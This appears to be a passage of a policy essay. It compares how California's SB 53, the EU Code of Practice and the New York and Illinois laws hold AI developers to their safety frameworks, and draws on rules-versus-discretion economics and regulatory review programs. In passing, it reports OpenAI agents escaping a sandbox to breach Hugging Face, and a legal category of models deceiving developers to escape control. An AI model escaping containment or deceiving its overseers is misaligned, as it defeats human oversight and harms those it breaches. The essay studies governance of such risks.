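The table compares four legal texts: the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). *S. 8828* amended New York's RAISE Act into its final form.

| | California | European Union | New York | Illinois |
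|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Who writes the thresholds | The developer | The developer, which must make them measurable and justify them | The developer | The developer |
| Must it follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes, if it has signed the Code | Yes | Yes |
| Changes | Publish a material change and a justification within 30 days | Log every change with reasons, and give regulators an unredacted copy within five business days | As in California | As in California |
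| Who checks | The Attorney General | The Commission's AI Office | The Attorney General and a new state office | An independent auditor every year, and the Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

The three state laws share much of their wording and apply to the same companies, those with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, security, outside assessors and the risks of using models inside the company. The laws set hardly any minimum content for these topics, so a developer could probably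 cover outside assessors by explaining that it seldom uses them.

New York's version is slightly stricter. Developers must describe their methods "in detail", and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services can add reporting rules, including one requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to the California State Assembly. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law does not require them. According to a later California Legislature analysis, legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made assessments of the risk from developers' internal use of their models confidential.

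Illinois restored the audits and moved them forward by two years. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated and how well its internal controls work. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. The audit also covers only compliance with the law, which includes following the developer's own framework, so an auditor could report that a developer had followed its framework faithfully even if the framework set a reckless threshold.

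The European arrangement is less direct. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and signing the voluntary Code is one way to show that they do. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A signatory sets its own risk tiers, the Code's name for thresholds, but it must include at least one that its model has not reached, add a safety margin for errors in testing, and explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Its framework must also be at least "state-of-the-art", so if other companies adopt a better safeguard, a signatory that doesn't may have to explain why.

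Signatories must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. Mintzberg would have distrusted any such forecast, but the Code's drafters limited the harm a wrong one can do. A developer may give a range or a probability distribution, and must state its assumptions. The safeguards depend on what the model can do, not on the forecast, so a bad forecast leaves the company less time to prepare, but the safeguards still apply.

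### A developer loosens a threshold

Suppose a large developer's framework requires stronger safeguards once a model completes 50% of a set of biology tasks. On March 1, 2027, the company has a new model that scores 55%, and the safeguards aren't ready. The company raises the threshold to 70%.

Under SB 53, the company must first decide whether the change is a "material modification", a term the law does not define (DLA Piper, 2025). A change that determines which safeguards a new model gets would be hard to call immaterial. But the company makes that decision itself, and nobody reviews it unless the Attorney General chooses to.

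If the change is material, the company has until March 31 to publish the new framework and a justification. It doesn't need permission or have to announce the change in advance. It could release the model on March 2 with its existing safeguards and explain the new threshold four weeks later. By the day of release, it must publish a report summarizing its risk assessments, their results and what it did to follow its framework, so an attentive reader might notice that something had changed. The law doesn't make clear whether the old threshold stays in force until the company publishes a new one. The Attorney General might argue that it does, and the company might reply that the law gives it 30 days.

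The Attorney General could sue if the company published late or gave no justification. The state would also have a case if the company had released the model in February, while its 50% rule was still in force. It could also object to a dishonest reason. If the company wrote that new studies had shown the tests were too pessimistic, but internal messages showed that it only wanted to beat a rival's launch, it would probably have made a "materially false or misleading statement". The exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith may protect many companies, because the evidence about dangerous abilities is usually ambiguous enough to support more than one honest reading.

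The state could not object that 70% is too high. SB 53 sets no standard for a good justification, so it would be enough for the developer to say that its competitors have no such threshold, if that were true. The law also gives the state no power to restore the old threshold or block the release. Its only penalty for breaking these rules is a fine.

In Europe, a signatory making the same change would have to give the AI Office the framework's full text by about March 8, with a log explaining how and why the text had changed. The Office could then ask why a 70% threshold still keeps the risk acceptable. The public might learn less, since a signatory has to publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risk. European officials would therefore get the reasons privately, but sooner and in more detail than the public in California would.

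### One document for the law, another for the company

In practice, a developer can often avoid the legal rules on revising frameworks by loosening a document they don't cover. In February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, SB 53 had been in force for nearly two months. But Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, and wrote that it meets the new legal requirements through other public documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. The most disputed revision to a frontier safety framework so far therefore probably fell outside those rules. Anthropic still published its reasons, in more detail than the law would have required.

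OpenAI has used two separate frameworks since May 2026. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the European Code. OpenAI still uses the older Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

The two documents overlap but differ in scope. The legal document applies mainly to released models above the computing thresholds in the laws. It covers internal models only "in some cases", when there is a risk that a model will get around human oversight. The Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on computing thresholds, and its restrictions apply to a Critical model during development. The legal document covers more kinds of risk, however, including nuclear and radiological weapons, loss of control, and "harmful manipulation", which is close to the persuasion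 category that OpenAI dropped from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. The European Code brought that subject back, though OpenAI lists no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach exploratory.

OpenAI also defines severe harm much more broadly in the legal document. The definition starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, figures taken from SB 53, while the Preparedness Framework's starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal document has three tiers, and for hacking and biological weapons the upper two roughly match the Preparedness Framework's two thresholds, High and Critical.

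The third tier for hacking matches the definition of Critical almost word for word, but OpenAI left out the promise to halt development that goes with Critical. In the legal document, OpenAI says only that it will not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and that it may approve continued development if the risk is acceptable.

The legal document has stricter rules for revision. OpenAI must publish material changes with reasons within 30 days, present them to a board committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, and assess the whole document at least once a year. If it finds that it has departed from the document in a way that matters under the European Code, it must draw up a plan to correct this. The company's lawyers oversee this process, while for the Preparedness Framework, safety staff recommend changes and company leaders decide. Mintzberg might have seen this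 as a new form of detachment, since lawyers are further from the training runs than safety staff are, but OpenAI's heads of safety and security can propose changes to the legal document.

SB 53 partly covers voluntary frameworks too, because it forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. If OpenAI falsely claimed to have halted the development of a Critical model, it could be liable even though the promise to halt is in its voluntary framework. If it made the promise sincerely and later changed its mind, the state would have a much weaker case. A court might also refuse to let a company decide which of its documents counts as its framework, though no court has yet ruled on this.

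### The July breach and the lack of enforcement

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. This is because the law narrowly defines the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report within 15 days. Most of the definition requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining category is a model that deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The breach doesn't clearly fit any of these.

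Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed state senator Scott Wiener's AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Wiener later wrote a narrower law, SB 53, and has said that narrowing it was a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

New York and Illinois shortened the reporting deadline to 72 hours but copied the same definition, so their laws would probably not cover a similar breach either. The European Code is broader. It requires a signatory to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody was hurt.

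The European Commission can now impose fines, but it still describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first choice for assessing compliance. If the talks don't resolve its concerns, the AI Office may use its formal powers, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* quotes the Digital SME Alliance, a trade group, which complained that Europe's response to the July breach "has been silence".

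By early December 2026, no enforcement action or formal finding against a developer over its framework had become public under either SB 53 or the European rules. This is weak evidence that companies are complying, because SB 53 had been in effect for less than a year, European regulators had been able to impose fines for only four months, and regulators may be investigating in private.

### Does the law reward vague promises?

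Under the state laws, a developer can be fined for breaking a promise that it wrote down, but not for leaving the promise out. A cautious lawyer will therefore prefer "we may consult outside experts" to "outside experts will test every model". OpenAI's legal document contains many phrases like the first. One security measure it lists is running models in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default", meaning that their outgoing connections are limited unless someone allows them. The agents in the July breach escaped from a sandbox. Their escape doesn't show that OpenAI failed to use sandboxes, but it would have broken a promise that no model would get out.

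This incentive is real, but its effect is easy to exaggerate. In April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, Stein-Perlman complained that OpenAI's safeguards were underspecified. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause mainly because competitors would not follow, and it didn't cite the fear of a fine. A $1 million fine is only 0.01% of a year's revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion. Lawyers may worry more that an official finding of a violation would discourage investors or help people who sue the company, but nobody outside the companies can measure how much this affects the drafting.

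Keeping a voluntary framework separate from the legal one may protect ambitious goals, because Anthropic would probably publish fewer and easier goals if every sentence in its Roadmap were enforceable. But outsiders then have to work out which document contains a promise and whether anyone can enforce it. A company can use its ambitious voluntary framework to win trust but fall back on the modest legal one when someone accuses it of breaking its word.

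These laws can also be read more favorably, as supplying some of the outside control that voluntary revision lacked. When Anthropic missed its testing deadline and then lengthened the interval in 2024, no outsider had authority over the matter. If a framework required by law contained a similar rule today, the late tests could be a violation, and the company would have to publish a reason for the longer interval. A company covered by SB 53 also can't simply withdraw its framework. Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents can report violations to the Attorney General, and the law protects them from retaliation. Their reports may matter more than the fine, because California has no auditors and would otherwise depend heavily on what companies publish.

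For the state laws, the first reading is more convincing on the content of the rules, and the second is more convincing on whether companies follow them. Legislators made it riskier for a company to break a rule quietly but left it easy to change the rule openly. That is a modest improvement, since an open change at least gives critics something to dispute. It does little to stop a company from loosening a threshold just before a model reaches it. An Illinois auditor will be able to establish when the company changed the threshold and whether it followed the old one until then, but will have no duty to judge whether the new one is safe.

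The European regime could do more, because a vague framework protects a developer less there. The AI Office can challenge a framework as inadequate even if the developer has followed every word of it, and the maximum fine for the company with $10 billion in revenue would be $300 million. Whether the Office can use this power well depends on its staff. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter called for 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit, higher pay for technical experts, and a separate team to follow the latest developments in AI, which they said was "nobody's job" because existing staff were so busy with urgent deadlines.

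## How a framework can change and still be held to account

Economists have long argued about whether a central bank should follow a fixed rule or use its judgment. A rule can be badly wrong in a crisis that nobody foresaw, while a government that can set monetary policy as it likes is tempted to stimulate the economy before an election. A developer choosing between a firm safety rule and a flexible one faces a similar problem. The economists were not writing about AI, but they worked out when each kind of policy fails and how to combine the two.

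### Why good judgment can be worse than a rule

Milton Friedman argued in 1948 that officials should follow fixed rules because they don't know how large the effects of their actions will be or when those effects will come. Kydland and Prescott (1977) also argued for rules in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They showed that even officials who know exactly what their policies will do, and who share the public's goals, can get worse results by doing whatever is best at each moment.

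Suppose a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain. If everyone believed it would never build dams and levees there, nobody would move in. But people know that once the houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them. So they build the houses, and the government builds the levees. Each decision is sensible at the time, yet the government ends up with houses it didn't want and a large bill. A law against building on the plain would have prevented both.

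Kydland and Prescott applied the same reasoning to inflation, using a standard relationship:

*u* = *u*\* + λ(*xᵉ* − *x*)

Here *u* is unemployment, *u*\* is its natural rate, *x* is inflation, *xᵉ* is the inflation people expect, and λ is a positive constant. Officials can push unemployment below its natural rate by letting inflation rise above what people expect. But people come to expect the higher inflation, so *xᵉ* catches up with *x* and unemployment returns to *u*\*. The country ends up with higher inflation but the same unemployment as it would have had under a binding rule of stable prices.

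A safety framework can fail in the same way. If a developer's managers expect to release the next model whether or not its safeguards are ready, they have less reason to pay for safeguards early. When the model is finished without them, releasing it with weak protection may look like the best remaining option. Anthropic wanted its first policy to act as a forcing function partly to avoid this.

A strict rule can do harm in an emergency. Nobody would want a central bank to keep inflation at exactly 2% through a war or a bank run. In 1992 the political scientist Susanne Lohmann proposed a compromise. The government appoints a central banker who is stricter about inflation than it is, but can dismiss or overrule the banker if it is willing to accept political damage. The banker can be strict in ordinary times, but in an extreme crisis gives way just far enough to avoid being dismissed or overruled.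 The government then gets some flexibility when it most needs it, without ever suffering the political damage.

Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, explains that the penalty for breaking a commitment comes from an audience that notices the breach and can act on it. Voters can remove a government, but few follow the details of monetary policy, so they tend to punish justified and unjustified departures alike. Bankers, economists and trade unions can tell the difference but have less power. Every year from 1973, Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced a target for the money supply. It regularly missed the target and explained why to a small, knowledgeable audience, and Lohmann reports that its reputation did not suffer.

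Safety frameworks have both kinds of audience. Karnofsky described an audience that makes few distinctions when he complained that people treated every loosening of Anthropic's policy as dishonorable. METR can make fine distinctions but has little power to punish. Lohmann thinks a good institution answers to several audiences that watch different things, because no single audience has both enough knowledge and enough power.

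### A simple model

Suppose the right level of safeguards for a new AI model is *m* + θ, where *m* is the level that seems right when the developer writes its framework and θ is the surprise. θ is positive if the AI model turns out to be more dangerous than expected and negative if it is less dangerous. On average θ is zero, and its variance, the average of θ², is σ². The loss from choosing the wrong level is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

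Under a fixed rule, the developer always sets safeguards at *m*, so the error is θ and the average loss is σ². A developer with discretion sees θ and can adjust for it. But it earns money from the model while other people would suffer much of the harm, so it sets safeguards too low by some amount *b*, and its loss is always *b*². The rule is therefore better when *b* is greater than σ, that is, when the developer's bias is larger than the typical surprise.

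As an illustration with invented numbers, let *b* be 3, and let θ be −4, −1, 1 or 4 with equal probability. The variance is (16 + 1 + 1 + 16) / 4 = 8.5, so the fixed rule loses 8.5 on average, while discretion loses 9.

Now suppose the developer may depart from the rule if it accepts a penalty. Its own preferred level is *m* + θ − 3, so it judges staying at *m* to be worse by (θ − 3)², which is 49, 16, 4 or 1 for the four values of θ. If the penalty is between 16 and 49, the developer departs only when θ is −4. It then goes too far, to *m* − 7 instead of *m* − 4, but the loss is 9, compared with 16 if it had stayed at *m*. The average loss falls to 6.75.

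| Loss when θ is | −4 | −1 | 1 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 16 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 8.5 |
| Discretion | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Rule with a costly exit | 9 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 6.75 |
| Costly exit, and an outsider who can tighten | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.75 |

When θ is 4, the rule is dangerously weak, but the developer doesn't use its exit. Safeguards should be at *m* + 4, but the developer would prefer *m* + 1, which is too close to the rule to justify using the exit. If an outsider can force the correct level in that case, the average loss drops to 2.75. Most of the improvement over the fixed rule comes from the outsider rather than the exit.

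The penalty for departing also has to be high enough. If it is between 4 and 16, the developer also departs when θ is −1, and the average loss rises to 8.75, slightly worse than having no exit. If it is between 1 and 4, the developer loosens in three cases out of four but never tightens, and the average loss is 10.75. This is worse than complete discretion, because a developer with complete discretion would have tightened a little when the danger was greatest.

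The escape clauses that METR, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote all allow a developer to loosen its safeguards. Anthropic's 2026 policy also changed the starting point. Williams and Freund observe that the old policy started from strong safeguards that Anthropic could weaken if competitors did not match them, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards that Anthropic will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The model suggests that the starting point matters a good deal, because a developer that prefers weak safeguards and starts with them has little reason to strengthen them.

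### What the model omits

In the model, the developer can see exactly how dangerous its new system is, but Anthropic and OpenAI both found that tests often can't settle the question. If tests reveal only half of the variance in θ, the developer's choice is still 3 too low on average, and it also has errors with a variance of 4.25, so the loss under discretion is 3² + 4.25 = 13.25. Discretion is valuable only if the developer knows something that the people who wrote the rule did not, so the zone of ambiguity weakens the case for it. It also weakens the case for outside tightening, since the outsider has to see the danger too.

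Another assumption is that somebody has set *m* honestly. Developers write their own frameworks, and a company that expects to be punished for breaking a rule can write an easier one. If it sets the rule too low by 1, the average loss under the rule rises from 8.5 to 9.5, and discretion becomes the better choice. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) describes a version of this problem in monetary policy. A strong commitment makes changing course more damaging for policymakers, so they hold back from making one. Severe punishment for every broken safety promise may likewise lead developers to make fewer promises.

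The averages also exclude the penalty for departing. A fine transfers money from one party to another, but lost trust hurts everyone who relied on the promise. Suppose the penalty is 20 and no one gains from it. The developer incurs it a quarter of the time, which adds 5 to the average loss of 6.75. The total of 11.75 is worse than the loss under the fixed rule, so it is important that people excuse justified departures, as the Bundesbank's audience did.

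Economists who studied fixed exchange rates found that an escape clause can cause the emergency it was meant for. When people expect a government to abandon its exchange rate, they sell its currency, which helps force the government to abandon the rate. Competing developers could cause a similar emergency. If each expects its rivals to drop their safeguards, each has a reason to move faster, and the rivals' haste then justifies everyone's use of the clause.

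Finally, squaring the errors penalizes excessive safeguards as much as inadequate ones when the errors are the same size. Excessive safeguards mainly cost money and delay useful products, but inadequate ones could kill thousands of people. If the model gave more weight to that harm, outside tightening would matter even more than in the illustration, and an easy exit would do more damage.

### Planned adaptation and the American air standards

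Regulators have tried to build revision into their rules, with mixed results. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) use the term "planned adaptation" for programs in which officials both commit in advance to re-evaluate an existing policy and make a systematic effort to produce new evidence for that evaluation.

Planned adaptation is rare. Presidents Carter, Reagan, Bush and Clinton all told federal agencies to reconsider their old rules, but McCray and colleagues found little sign that the orders changed much. They examined 32 American initiatives for revising regulations, mostly in health, safety and the environment, and counted only five as planned adaptation. Six others were promises to review rules every few years, and they could not confirm that anyone had kept any of them. Some agencies changed rules without studying their effects, and others did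 the studies but left the rules as they were. The highway safety agency, for instance, published reports on how its past rules had worked, but its staff did not know of anyone using them to revise a rule. A developer's promise to review its framework every year is therefore weak evidence that the developer will learn anything.

The best-developed of the five programs covers air pollution. In 1977 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for major air pollutants every five years. Agency scientists first summarize what is known about how a pollutant affects people. A committee of outside specialists then checks whether the summary is sound and up to date. Policy officials wait for that check before considering whether to recommend a new standard to the head of the agency.

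Congress also paid for a ten-year research program on particulate matter, tiny particles in the air, aimed at the questions the next reviews would have to answer. The EPA had originally measured all suspended particles because people were worried about visible smoke. When studies found that smaller particles did more harm, it changed the standard to cover those under 10 micrometers, and later added limits for those under 2.5. The agency used the reviews to change what it measured as well as how much it allowed. AI developers may likewise need to change tests that turn out to measure the wrong thing.

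By 2009 the EPA had changed the particulate standard three times. Across all the pollutants, it had tightened some standards and relaxed others, which suggests that the reviews did not simply favor one side. But it often missed the five-year deadline for reviews. The program needed outsiders who could force the agency to act, because the EPA began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to.

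Aviation has a version that depends on events instead of dates. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, while a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), licenses the aircraft. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10 aircraft and critics charged that the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House had resisted the board's recommendations. FAA staff can help with an investigation but may not take part in deciding the probable cause. The board can't rewrite the FAA's rules, but the authorities have carried out more than 80% of the well over 10,000 recommendations it has made across all forms of transportation.

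In all five programs, the people who assess the evidence are separate from the people who decide whether to change the rule. This protects the evidence from people who have a stake in the decision. It differs from the detachment that Mintzberg criticized because the assessors work closely with the evidence. An accident investigator, for example, spends more time with the wreckage than the officials who wrote the rules do.

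McCray and colleagues also found that a scheduled review gives people a reason to pay for research. If everybody considers a rule permanent, nobody gains much by finding out whether it works. But scheduled reviews also need funding. American reviews of nutrition standards took place about every five years, but became irregular after the review program lost its core government funding in the mid-1990s.

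The agencies did not choose these arrangements. Officials worried that it was unfair to enforce a rule they might soon relax, that frequent changes would make them look weak, and that they lacked the resources to reopen old decisions. Regulated companies often prefer a poor but stable rule to one that keeps changing, because they have to plan around it. AI developers have been much more willing to revise their rules, perhaps because those rules apply to the developers themselves.

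Five-year reviews would be far too slow for AI. If METR's estimate of a doubling every 3.6 months held, models' time horizons would double more than sixteen times between reviews. Reviews that follow an accident, a near miss or a surprising test result suit AI better, provided that someone outside the developer can start one.

### Experimentalist governance and Europe's rivers

*Experimentalism in Transnational Governance* (Sabel and Zeitlin, 2011) describes a way to govern when nobody knows the right answer in advance or has the power to impose one. Central and local bodies, with other interested parties, agree on broad goals and ways to measure progress. The local bodies may pursue the goals however they like. In return, they must report regularly and submit to a peer review that compares their results with those of others who tried different methods. Everyone then revises the goals, measures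 and procedures based on what the reviews find.

It resembles the planned emergence that Grant found in oil companies, with peer review added. It also has some appeal for AI. Developers could be the local bodies, each with its own safeguards, and a regulator could set the broad goal and compare the results. The European Code of Practice already comes close to this in places, since a signatory sets its own tiers but must keep up with the state of the art.

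*Experimentalist Governance* (Sabel and Zeitlin, 2012) uses the European Union's Water Framework Directive as an example. The directive sets a common goal of "good status" for rivers, lakes and other waters. National authorities decide how to reach it in plans for each river basin, and they work out common methods together.

The results have been poor. The original deadline was 2015, and the final one is 2027. According to the European Environment Agency's *Ecological status of surface waters*, only 39.6% of the EU's surface waters had good ecological status in 2021. The agency also reports little improvement since 2010 and expects countries to miss the 2027 deadline at the current rate. Yet governments did learn. The European Commission's announcement *Commission reports show faster progress is needed across Europe to protect waters* credits them with better monitoring and knowledge of their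 waters and with higher spending.

This is close to what McCray and colleagues call learning without changing. For an AI regulator, it is a warning that regular reports and comparisons can improve everyone's knowledge of a problem for years without solving it. A stricter directive might not have done better, because rivers recover slowly and farming and industry are hard to clean up under any law.

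The EU is now arguing about how to change the directive. The Commission announced a revision in December 2025, and environmental groups complained in September 2026 to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates poor administration (BNN Bloomberg, *EU faces complaint over plan to simplify more environmental laws*, 2026). They argued that the Commission had not gathered the relevant evidence before announcing the change (Wetlands International Europe, *Our complaint to the Ombudswoman*, 2026). That month, Euractiv's *Von der Leyen songe à une nouvelle législation européenne sur l'eau* reported that the Commission's president was considering a broader water law instead. The groups had an official body to take their complaint to, but nobody outside Anthropic had anything comparable when the company withdrew its pledge to pause.

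Experimentalism has had more success elsewhere. Diplomatic Courier's *Governance for a healthy economy* describes how Sabel and the political scientist David Victor built their case on the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which cut the use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The layer is now on course to recover fully. McCray and colleagues also mention the protocol because it includes a procedure for responding to new information. At ARPA-E, an American agency that funds energy research, program directors and researchers revise each project's goals together. The agency ends projects that keep missing their goals and can't be fixed. Ditta cites a finding that ARPA-E projects produce patents at a higher rate than other Department of Energy projects.

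ARPA-E researchers can revise their goals but lose their projects if they keep failing, so a framework can allow revision and still impose real consequences. The comparison with AI safety is limited, because a failed ARPA-E project wastes only a research grant and the agency can absorb many such losses. A regulator would also find peer review harder among AI developers than among water authorities, because AI developers compete and have good reasons to hide their best methods from each other. Some of the evidence reviewers would need could also help an attacker.

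### Four ways to account for a risk

Developers have tried four arrangements: fixed thresholds, public goals on which the developer grades itself, periodic risk reports, and safety arguments that reviewers examine before each training run. The table compares what happens under each when a developer falls short.

| | Who explains | Who checks | How soon a failure shows | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
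| Fixed thresholds | The developer, when a model comes close | Anyone who can run the test, if the developer has published it | At the next test, if the result is clear | Stronger safeguards or a halt, unless the developer changes the rule |
| Graded public goals | The developer, at each target date | The developer, though readers can compare its grade with the goal | By the target date, often months away | Embarrassment |
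| Periodic risk reports | The developer, with senior executives signing | Staff and readers, and outside reviewers in some cases | Within about six months | Criticism, and sometimes a board vote |
| Safety arguments for each run | The team that trains the model | A dissenting colleague and senior leaders | Before or during the run | A veto or a pause |

Having colleagues review a safety argument can catch a failure soonest, but this arrangement is the hardest for outsiders to see. A colleague may find the flaw before training starts, while the public may never learn that the argument existed. A fixed threshold is the easiest for outsiders to check if it is a published test, but such a test, like Magic's programming score, may be a poor guide to danger.

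Public goals work best for things a developer can build, such as a better system for finding jailbreaks. They are a poor way to decide whether a particular model is safe enough to release, because a company can meet all its goals and still have a dangerous model. However, Williams and Freund think it is easier to judge whether Anthropic's plans are realistic from its Roadmap than from its old policy.

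Risk reports cover more ground than the other three, but a report has no automatic consequence. Williams and Freund argue that if a company paused because it thought the risk was too high, people would notice, and the pause might prompt other companies or governments to act. They doubt that anyone would react as strongly if the company published a report with the same conclusion and released the model anyway.

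Outside review would help with both the goals and the reports, but there are few qualified reviewers. Anthropic argues that it can't yet promise broader review because no well-established organizations exist to carry it out. Williams and Freund reply that a promise to work with such organizations would help create them by showing they would have a customer. Anthropic does have an outside party check every year whether it followed its main procedures. The check can show whether the company produced a report on time, but not whether the report was right.

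A developer could use all of these arrangements for different tasks. It could state the obligation as a threshold, apply it to a particular run with a safety argument, and explain to outsiders in a report how it reached its decisions. None of these arrangements settles what happens when the developer wants to change the obligation.

### Minimum conditions for accountable change

When a developer loosens a rule, it should publish its reasons before the new rule takes effect, so that critics can object in time to influence the decision. California's deadline of 30 days after a material change is too late, because the model may already be in use by then. The explanation should include the old and new wording, the evidence for the change and the models it will affect.

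Advance notice can delay a sensible correction, and details about weak safeguards could help an attacker. The developer could limit the delay by applying the waiting period only to looser rules and letting stricter ones start at once. It could give the sensitive details to an independent reviewer. But it isn't always obvious whether a change loosens or tightens the rules. Anthropic presented its successive definitions of the AI research threshold as clearer or better aimed, and one of them was also harder to meet. In doubtful cases, the developer should have to treat the change as a loosening unless a reviewer disagrees.

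Developers also need to keep a record of whether they met each old promise, when it stopped applying and why. After changing a threshold, a developer could report its next results against both the old and new versions, so that outsiders could see whether the change affected any real model. Anthropic's changelog is a good start, but it left out the widening of the escape clause in 2024, so someone other than the developer should check the record.

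Karnofsky would object that such a record could make companies afraid to admit mistakes, and Cukierman and colleagues' work suggests that they might respond by promising less. This objection is serious if readers treat every entry as a broken promise. The record should therefore distinguish between a promise the developer broke and one it withdrew in advance for a stated reason. The Bundesbank kept its reputation through many missed targets because its audience could tell a good explanation from an excuse. It is fair that a company whose explanations are usually poor has more to fear from the record.

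The person who assesses the evidence for a change should not be the one who wants it. In the American programs, separate bodies assessed the evidence. A developer could ask an outside group such as METR whether the evidence supports a proposed rule before the company's leaders decide. Outsiders know less about a developer's systems than its own staff do, and a reviewer who depends on the company for access or money may become too friendly. Both problems are reasons to give reviewers more access and secure funding rather than let the company judge its own case.

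In the model, outside tightening brought the largest improvement, because a developer has little reason to tighten a weak rule on its own. Outsiders therefore need a way to start the process. The trigger could be a serious incident, a reviewer's finding that a risk assessment is inadequate, or a formal petition. American law has had a mild version of the petition since 1946. People affected by a federal rule can ask the agency to change it, and the agency must explain why if it refuses to consider the request.

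Outsiders can be wrong or unsure too, as METR was about Anthropic's early warning mark, and rivals could abuse a petition to slow each other down. A trigger should therefore lead first to temporary safeguards and a prompt investigation, not to a permanent rule. The developer can remove the extra safeguards if the investigation finds that the alarm was false. If the outsider can only make recommendations, as the aviation board does, somebody else needs the power to act on them, as the FAA does when it compels an airline to comply. Most of the people who now review frontier models have no power to compel anyone.

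Finally, a framework should have a floor, a minimum set of safeguards that the developer can't lower without the consent of somebody independent. In the illustration, the developer departed from its framework and went down to *m* − 7 when *m* − 4 was right. If it could not go below *m* − 4 without that consent, the average loss would fall from 2.75 to 0.5, for any penalty for departing between 16 and 40. A floor set slightly too low, at *m* − 5, would still reduce the loss to 0.75.

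Developers will object that a floor could put a careful company at a disadvantage to careless ones, and that it might lock in a safeguard that later proves useless. The objection is reasonable if the floor includes protection against the most capable states, which nobody knows how to provide quickly. It is much weaker if the floor covers only safeguards that already work at a tolerable cost, such as Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons. A regulator could remove most of the competitive disadvantage by applying that floor to every large developer, and could replace a useless safeguard with one that protects at least as well.

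Anthropic has promised to keep those protections whatever its competitors do, but it can still rewrite its own policy. Williams and Freund also note that the policy doesn't make clear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet even its unconditional commitments. A floor has to specify in advance whether the developer will pause in that case, and someone other than the developer has to be able to enforce it.
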